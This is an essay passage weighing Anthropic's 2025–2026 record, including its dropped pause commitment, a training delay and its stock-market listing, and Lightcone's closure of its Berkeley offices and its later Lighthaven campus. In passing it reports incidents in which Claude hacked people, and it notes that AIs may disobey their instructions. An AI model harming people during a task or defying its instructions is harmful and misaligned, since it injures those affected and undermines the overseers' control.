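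He is also wary of any case for Anthropic that relies on it doing the right thing even when that would cripple its business. He thinks it may someday need to drop out of the race alone, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. So he does not really answer Habryka's doubt about how Anthropic will behave when it matters. His case rests more on work that hurts its business less, such as research and better industry standards. That work could justify Anthropic's existence even if it stayed in the race when it should leave, but only if the benefits outweigh the harm from the acceleration it causes.

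Carlsmith also concedes several drawbacks to his own move. Most of the danger may come from AIs that disobey their instructions, and better-written instructions would not help much with that. He accepts that too many safety researchers already work at Anthropic and that he is adding to the problem. He negotiated the freedom to write about AI without the company's approval, except about his work there, but he expects some social pressure and knows his views may drift towards his colleagues'.

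A reader asked him when Anthropic should drop out, and quoted an answer from Holden Karnofsky, who had also moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. Speaking only for himself, Karnofsky said he would want no part in building an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If he was unsure what the AI wanted, he would ask what a pause could achieve. A pause might persuade governments and other labs to act, or they might laugh and carry on. This is sensible, but it makes the decision depend on a political guess by people who have strong reasons to keep going.

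### Anthropic's record in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has reached the frontier. Epoch AI (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the company's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on an index that combines many benchmarks. A week later, Epoch found that OpenAI's newest model roughly tied with Fable 5.2. This confirms the first part of the argument, and it means that nobody can now defend Anthropic by saying that it only keeps up with rivals to study their kind of model.

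In October 2026, Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI-safety advocate, publicly discussed whether this position has brought useful influence. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply, in which he called his strategy a "race to the top", meaning that Anthropic raises standards across the industry by showing that AI can be built responsibly. He said he had learned repeatedly that this works much better from the frontier. As evidence, he cited Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, at a time when regulation was unpopular, and said the company had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. He also cited strict filters against biological weapons, a delayed model release and support for limits on chip exports, all of which he said had cost the company money.

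SB 53 is good evidence that Anthropic has influence, although Amodei is not a neutral judge of how much. But a company can also use influence to weaken regulation. Calvin pointed to a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, which would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have better handled both the bill and a letter to Congress that blamed a "misconfiguration" for incidents in which Claude hacked people. His reply also answers part of Pace's old complaint, since Amodei now explains his views at length.

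Anthropic has weakened its promises to hold back, which supports Habryka's objection more than anything else the company did in these two years. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. The policy used to commit the company to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, and Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. His defence has some merit because, as Karnofsky said, a pause that nobody else joins may achieve little. But when a company makes a promise in advance, outsiders can check whether it keeps it, and without that promise they have to trust its leaders' judgement at the time.

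Habryka had already been asking for ways to rely less on trust. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, asked for suggestions in *evhub's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread he began in 2022, and by June 2025 Habryka had replied with a list. He wanted genuinely independent members on the trust that helps oversee the company, and an end to shareholders' power to override it. He also wanted Anthropic to clarify what it had promised in its early years about not advancing the state of the art. Finally, he thought the company should say openly that the present path to AGI carries an unacceptable risk, and ask governments to stop, delay or hinder that path. Carlsmith says something similar about the risk as an individual. A commenter on his essay noted that many of Anthropic's staff seemed to agree with such statements, but the company's lobbying did not reflect them.

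*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reported Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. According to Ali (2026), Hubinger agreed that people inside the company believed AI could kill everyone. He put the chance of that within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan to solve the problem. Carlsmith had named Hubinger as someone who does good by working there. Hubinger's candour shows that safety staff can speak frankly without leaving, which counts in favour of working inside. But the company's own researchers still say it has no plan after more than five years, which is less encouraging.

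A month later Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, rejected the idea that safety-minded people do the most good inside frontier AI companies and told them to leave (Bengio (2026), *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*). His standing gives the advice weight, but it is not new evidence about how much insiders change their companies' decisions. Insiders with little influence mainly make their company look safer and work better. But if insiders do change decisions a lot, a mass departure would leave the most powerful models to people who worry less about safety.

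The Center for AI Safety published its statement on 18 November. It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026). The organisers also cited the dropped commitment to pause. The signers included both safety researchers and people who want AI to go faster, and *AISN #86* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The petition weakens the claim that Anthropic gains influence by being credible on safety, since many of the people best placed to vouch for it have publicly refused, though a petition cannot show that a company is unsafe.

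Twelve days later, Anthropic did hold back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. These delays are the best evidence so far that Anthropic will accept a disadvantage that its rivals have not forced on it.

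However, the delay probably gains very little time. The AI Futures Project (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Even Christiano's low estimate of the acceleration from ChatGPT was one to four weeks. These are rough estimates of different things, but if they are right, Anthropic would need several such delays to offset even a small acceleration. The delay could matter much more if other labs copied it, and whether they do would also be a fair test of Anthropic's influence.

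### What the stock-market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Shultz (2026) wrote in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that the company now employed new billionaires and multimillionaires with some sympathy for EA. Kathleen Stock (2026) noted in *Effective Altruism's big payday* that the founders had each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth and that other staff had pledged shares worth billions. A former employee recalled being asked in his interview whether he would commit two thirds of his shares to charity, and said he could not tell whether the job depended on his answer.

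These pledges reduce the staff's personal reasons to protect the share price, but they add a charitable one. An employee who replied to Carlsmith's essay said that relatively early staff could have Anthropic match their donations three to one, on up to half of their shares. Later staff get a smaller match, one to one on up to a quarter of their shares. If an early employee with $10 million in shares donates half, Anthropic adds $15 million, so charities get $20 million and the employee keeps $5 million. If the match also consists of shares and the price then halves, the employee loses $2.5 million and the charities lose $10 million. An employee who cares about those charities therefore has a larger conflict of interest than their own holdings suggest.

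Carlsmith decided to accept shares for now and keep the question under review. He wanted money to give away, but also for security and to help his family, and he acknowledged that this created a real conflict of interest. He also thought that if only safety staff gave up their shares to avoid this conflict, they would earn much less than capabilities staff, and some strong researchers might choose capabilities work instead. Another Anthropic employee said that the value of their shares hardly affected their judgement, and that their friends and status at the company probably affected it more. A critic replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them, and the employee agreed.

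The conflict extends beyond the staff. Jaan Tallinn, one of Anthropic's early backers, has described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that well-known founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere. He may well be right, but he still has the incentive once he has invested. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argued that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and that other people should now lead the opposition to them. In his 2023 messages, Habryka worried about trusting Anthropic's leaders. Since the listing, many of the people and charities that might hold those leaders to account also stand to lose money if Anthropic slows down.

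## Did closing the offices follow from the critique?

Even if Habryka and Pace were right about the community's record, that alone doesn't show that Lightcone should close a workspace in Berkeley. Habryka's reason was that the offices supported an existing community he no longer trusted. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, he wrote that he had thought of them as "pouring gas into this existing engine".

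### The amplification argument

A project that mainly makes other people more effective does good if their work does good, and harm if their work does harm. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that, because they work in an office, 70% of its users each do 1 unit of good and the other 30% each do 3 units of harm. The average effect is negative, although most users do good:

$$0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$$

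If the office turns away half of the harmful group and leaves their desks empty, the sum becomes positive:

$$0.7 \times 1 - 0.15 \times 3 = +0.25$$

This only works if the people choosing the users can tell the two groups apart:

| Who gets a desk (invented numbers) | Good | Harm | Sum per original user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.70 | 0.90 | −0.20 |
| All of the good group, half of the harmful group | 0.70 | 0.45 | +0.25 |
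| Three quarters of the good group, half of the harmful group | 0.525 | 0.45 | +0.075 |
| Half of each group, chosen at random | 0.35 | 0.45 | −0.10 |

This office would be just barely worth having if it turned away a quarter of the harmful users and nobody else. Turning people away at random would only make the loss smaller. So someone can distrust a community as a whole and still have good reason to run an office for part of it, if they choose that part well.

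### Who got a desk

Lightcone mostly relied on the ecosystem's opinion of people, since Pace had come to choose whom to welcome mainly by their standing there. He explained in the comments that this was deliberate, and that he had asked what a good custodian of the EA community would do with the offices more than what he or Lightcone wanted. For instance, he would try to welcome the first effective altruist from some country or organisation, even if their work did not excite him, because he thought the community would benefit from better connections between its parts.

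This policy makes sense while good standing is a fair sign of good work, and Pace thought it was becoming less reliable. He saw more people who had come for an interesting, well-paid job among friendly nerds. One person he interviewed often couldn't tell whether newcomers were curious about research or were working out how to get rewarded, because both groups asked similar questions. Someone else joined the offices saying they were looking for the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano. When Pace asked which of Yudkowsky's qualities they wanted, they said they didn't know much about him and had got the phrase from a colleague.

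Some of his evidence is weak. He complained that a person with less than a year in the field had listed "Biorisk" as an area of expertise on a conference profile. A commenter called this trivial because the app barely explained what counted as expertise, and some people probably listed whatever they were working on. A few anecdotes can't show what share of the offices' users came for the wrong reasons, and a careerist can still do useful research.

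Habryka worried more about what the offices did to the people around them. They had opened at about the same time as Constellation, another Berkeley centre for AI-safety work, and he thought the extra money and status had made the community's inner circles much worse. Even he worried about being left out, though he was better connected than most. He feared the offices had formalized a social hierarchy that had little to do with anything he valued. If the awkward people he had felt pressure to keep out were good thinkers, Lightcone was turning away some of the people it most wanted.

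He saw a similar pressure on LessWrong. Influential people had asked him to moderate posts arguing that OpenAI did not take alignment very seriously, that gene drives (engineered genes that spread through a wild population) were a good way to fight malaria, or that people should work on enhancing human intelligence. He thought LessWrong users would have discussed most of this openly seven years earlier. This matters for the amplification argument because a community that can't discuss other plans is less likely to notice that its current plan is bad.

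Habryka suspected he might be rationalising his own alienation, and he admitted he did not know whether researchers who left Berkeley became more productive or only thought so. These are good reasons to be cautious about his general impression that people were thinking less clearly. They matter less for the moderation requests, which were specific events he could describe.

### Pace's reasons and Habryka's

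Pace had several reasons for closing the offices that would have applied even in a healthy community. He thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of his week in a space, and ideally half, to know how well it was working. Lightcone now had two sites. He also found it hard to experiment, because once the team had promised people a desk, its main job was to stay out of their way. He would have preferred to get to know the SERI MATS trainees at a four-day workshop and then invest in a smaller number of the best.

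He was also disappointed by how little people invested in each other. Few new projects started in the offices except between people who already had a long history together. He thought people who care about a place make songs and in-jokes about it, and he soon felt that this wouldn't happen at the offices. He named exceptions, including Alex Mennen's maths talks and a group researching shard theory, an account of how AI systems come to have values.

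Lightcone had planned to move the offices into the hotel, which would have left it with one site, so the cost of running two doesn't explain why it abandoned that plan. The other practical reasons explain it better, because they would apply to free long-term desks anywhere.

In the comments, Pace said he had wanted to move on mainly because he thought the team could do something greater. Even in the last six months, he had mostly believed the offices were worth running. Habryka questioned whether they did any good at all. On Pace's view, Lightcone should have closed the offices only once it had something better to do, but if Habryka's fear was right, closing them would have been an improvement even if the team then did nothing.

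Pace did not think money had much to do with the decision, and expected that Open Philanthropy would have kept paying for the offices. One commenter thought money should have mattered more. They guessed that the offices had 30 full-time users who would each be a third less productive elsewhere, so the offices added the work of 10 full-time people. They claimed the same money could support 50 people in Europe who would otherwise not be working on AI risk.

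That comparison used the mistaken cost of $185,000 a month. At the correct $116,250, the money would support about 31 people. Over 100 people had regular access to the offices, and if 100 of them each gained a third of a month's work every month, the offices added the work of about 33 people. Europe's advantage therefore shrinks to threefold at most, and possibly to nothing, depending on how many users worked there full-time.

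The Lightcone team replied that free money mostly attracts people who will nominally try to please whoever is giving it. They thought free offices were worthwhile only in an ecosystem that already had good teams and incentives, where resources would be used well even if the people handing them out were not very discerning. This is a reasonable answer to the commenter, but it also explains why Habryka could not go on with the offices, since he no longer believed that Berkeley was such an ecosystem.

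### Objections in the comments

Several people asked why Lightcone did not just choose its users more carefully. One thought that even if the ecosystem was harmful overall, it was highly unlikely that every project helping it was bad. Pace answered that the offices existed to support the EA community, and that Lightcone could not decide on its own who belonged to it. He compared himself to someone who works in a well-run branch of a company whose CEO is stealing money, because even a good branch keeps the company going.

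This explains why Lightcone had not been more selective, but not why it could not change. Pace wanted "a far more discerning boundary" around whatever he built next, so he evidently thought selection could work. Closing the offices was probably the easier way to become more selective, since the team would otherwise have had to tell many users individually that they no longer qualified.

A commenter also asked how office space in Berkeley could lead to another FTX. Pace imagined a charismatic person with terrible ethics who gets into the offices because of their good standing in the community, recruits talented people who expect to do good, and then uses them for something corrupt. The commenter objected that Bankman-Fried's standing came from his money. The reply was that he had also spent years around EA, held sophisticated ethical views and persuaded respected people to work with him. Lightcone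 would probably have let him in if the offices had existed five years earlier, when he was starting his trading firm, and he had asked to join. This is a believable account of how admission could fail, although Bankman-Fried built FTX without the offices.

The offices' link to the AI companies was more direct. One reply from the Lightcone side described "causing people to work at" OpenAI and Anthropic as a huge component of the offices. This surprised a commenter who did similar community-building in France, where people wanted to slow the labs down or do alignment work. If the claim is true, it is the best evidence that these particular offices did harm. Lightcone could have tested it by counting the users who went on to work at the labs, but the founders gave no figures.

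Another reader complained that the post considered only the harm the offices might have done. The offices clearly had benefits, such as the faster learning that one summer user described. In 2023 Open Philanthropy surveyed about 350 people, many of whom it thought were doing the most promising work on global catastrophic risks. About 15 put Lightcone's work outside LessWrong among their four most important influences, compared with 40 for LessWrong without Yudkowsky's writing and 125 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The survey covered most of the time the offices were open, though Lightcone was also doing other things then.

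None of this rebuts Habryka's argument, which accepts that the offices helped their users. On his view, a person who learns three times as fast and then joins a lab is a bigger problem than one who learns slowly. Eli Rose, who worked on Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, said the survey was bad at capturing harm and that most of the people who answered it had benefited.

The closure may not have changed much. One commenter believed that the organisations in the offices had raised money for a new office within a few weeks, from the same pool of funders that supported Lightcone. Pace had offered to introduce tenants to WeWork, where they could rent private rooms for $1,000 to $6,000 a month. FAR, one of the three resident organisations, opened its own shared workspace in Berkeley, FAR Labs, the same year.

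If most users moved to another office, closing Lightcone's prevented little harm and destroyed little benefit. In that case, the main effect was to free Lightcone's own staff to do something else, which supports Pace's reason for closing more than Habryka's.

### Could Lightcone have improved the ecosystem?

*Navigating an ecosystem that might or might not be bad*, a September 2023 conversation between Habryka and kave, discussed an alternative to leaving. kave argued that an ecosystem consists of what people in it do, so Habryka could improve it by building something good. Habryka already influenced LessWrong by moderating, commenting and designing features that encouraged better discussion. kave did not think this empowered people indiscriminately.

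Habryka agreed that he had some influence, but he doubted it would keep LessWrong from becoming mainly a source of recruits for AI companies, or that it would have helped anyone notice FTX earlier. He compared himself to an employee whose CEO is easily manipulated, and said he had to give the ecosystem resources to survive in it. He also feared that social pressure would change his beliefs about alignment without his noticing. In the toy example, kave thought Habryka could change the proportions of good and harmful users, while Habryka thought he could mostly just make both groups more effective.

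He did try to change the proportions. In a later LessWrong discussion, he said he had spent about 40% of the previous year and a half trying to reform EA, with perhaps a small positive effect, and had found it exhausting. By then he thought reform was unlikely, and said he had taken actions to get the EA community to shut down or disappear. His experience supports his doubts about steering, though he was judging his own attempt.

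The amplification argument also applies to LessWrong, which is free and helps anyone who uses it. Habryka had listed his work on the site among the things that might have been bad for the world, yet Lightcone kept running it. In partial defence, kave argued that Habryka can publicly criticise prominent users on the site when they do something he dislikes. Providing desks does not give him that opportunity. Still, Lightcone never applied the argument as broadly as Habryka first stated it.

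### Lighthaven

Lightcone turned the Rose Garden Inn into Lighthaven, a campus of seven buildings. The announcement, *the lighthaven campus is open for bookings*, offered lower prices to projects the team thought were good for the world, but also invited a wide variety of other customers in order to cover costs. During LessWrong's later review of 2023 posts, a reader asked how this differed from the offices, and whether Lightcone had decided the ecosystem was fine after all.

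Habryka said Lighthaven differed from the offices in three ways. It mostly charges for things, which he said made people behave less strangely and sycophantically towards Lightcone. It has 10 to 20 permanent residents, including the team, while the offices had over 100. It is also more carefully curated and less insular, with large events for people from neighbouring communities. He felt good about supporting the residents, but thought giving the same services to everyone who had used the offices would probably be harmful. Another reply pointed out that Pace had described something like Lighthaven in 2023, when he wrote that he would prefer an ongoing festival of events, perhaps with a small office attached.

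Lightcone asked groups it already knew to state the most they would pay, estimated the extra cost of hosting them, and charged the midpoint. On average, groups valued an event at about twice the extra cost. If hosting a group costs $100,000, the group values the event at $200,000, pays $150,000 and gains $50,000. With free space, as in the old offices, it would gain $200,000. Charging therefore removes three quarters of the benefit, but it does so for helpful and harmful groups alike, so only the choice of guests can change whether the total effect is good or bad.

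Habryka used these figures to argue that Lighthaven deserves donations. He calculated that $3.1 million of event revenue in 2025 meant about $4.1 million of value to the groups that came, which was more than the campus cost to run. But he said this argument holds only for someone who already thinks those groups are worth funding. In 2023 he no longer believed that about the people in the offices, so his case for Lighthaven depends on his having chosen better groups this time.

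Not everyone thinks he has. In November 2025, Mikhail Samin objected in *reasons against donating to lightcone infrastructure* that Lighthaven had hosted an event where Sam Altman spoke. Habryka replied that many of the post's claims about him and Lightcone were false, and asked readers not to change their minds because of it. Lighthaven was still busy in September 2026, when Thornton (2026), in *Public hands*, portrayed its guests as soft-handed people enjoying a world they had made for themselves. Her account is hostile and covers a single visit, but it differs from Habryka's description of the place.

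### Lightcone's money and present work

By late 2024, Habryka was calling Lightcone "the primary infrastructure provider for the rationality and AI safety communities" in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, an appeal for about $3 million. He had kept Lightcone in the ecosystem, but it had lost its largest institutional funder. Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, had stopped funding rationalist community-building, so Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, could no longer recommend grants to Lightcone. Habryka blamed political and reputational constraints. Rose nonetheless thought LessWrong had been strongly positive for AI safety, and said Open Philanthropy had never decided how much more it would have given.

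Most of Lightcone's donations now come from private donors. Lighthaven nearly covered its costs in 2025, with revenue of $3.2 million and expenses of $3.6 million, and the other projects needed about $1.7 million. Habryka asked for $2 million to continue as usual in 2026 and said Lightcone would probably shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. By June 2026, the donation page for Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155, just above that minimum, though the total may not have included every gift.

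Much of Lightcone's recent work tries to inform the public directly. It built the websites for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how advanced AI might arrive, and for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the danger. Habryka credited Lightcone with about 30% of the scenario's impact. He guessed that the attention these projects drew had made the world better, but said this was "certainly not obvious". He has continued Lightcone's work while still unsure that it does good.

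For 2026, he also hoped to help distribute donations from the staff of Anthropic, one of the companies that had led him to doubt the offices. He thought these donations could exceed $5 billion a year by the end of 2026 if the company went public. He admitted that Lightcone's fairly adversarial stance towards the labs made it an awkward choice for the job, but he saw no one else likely to do it well.
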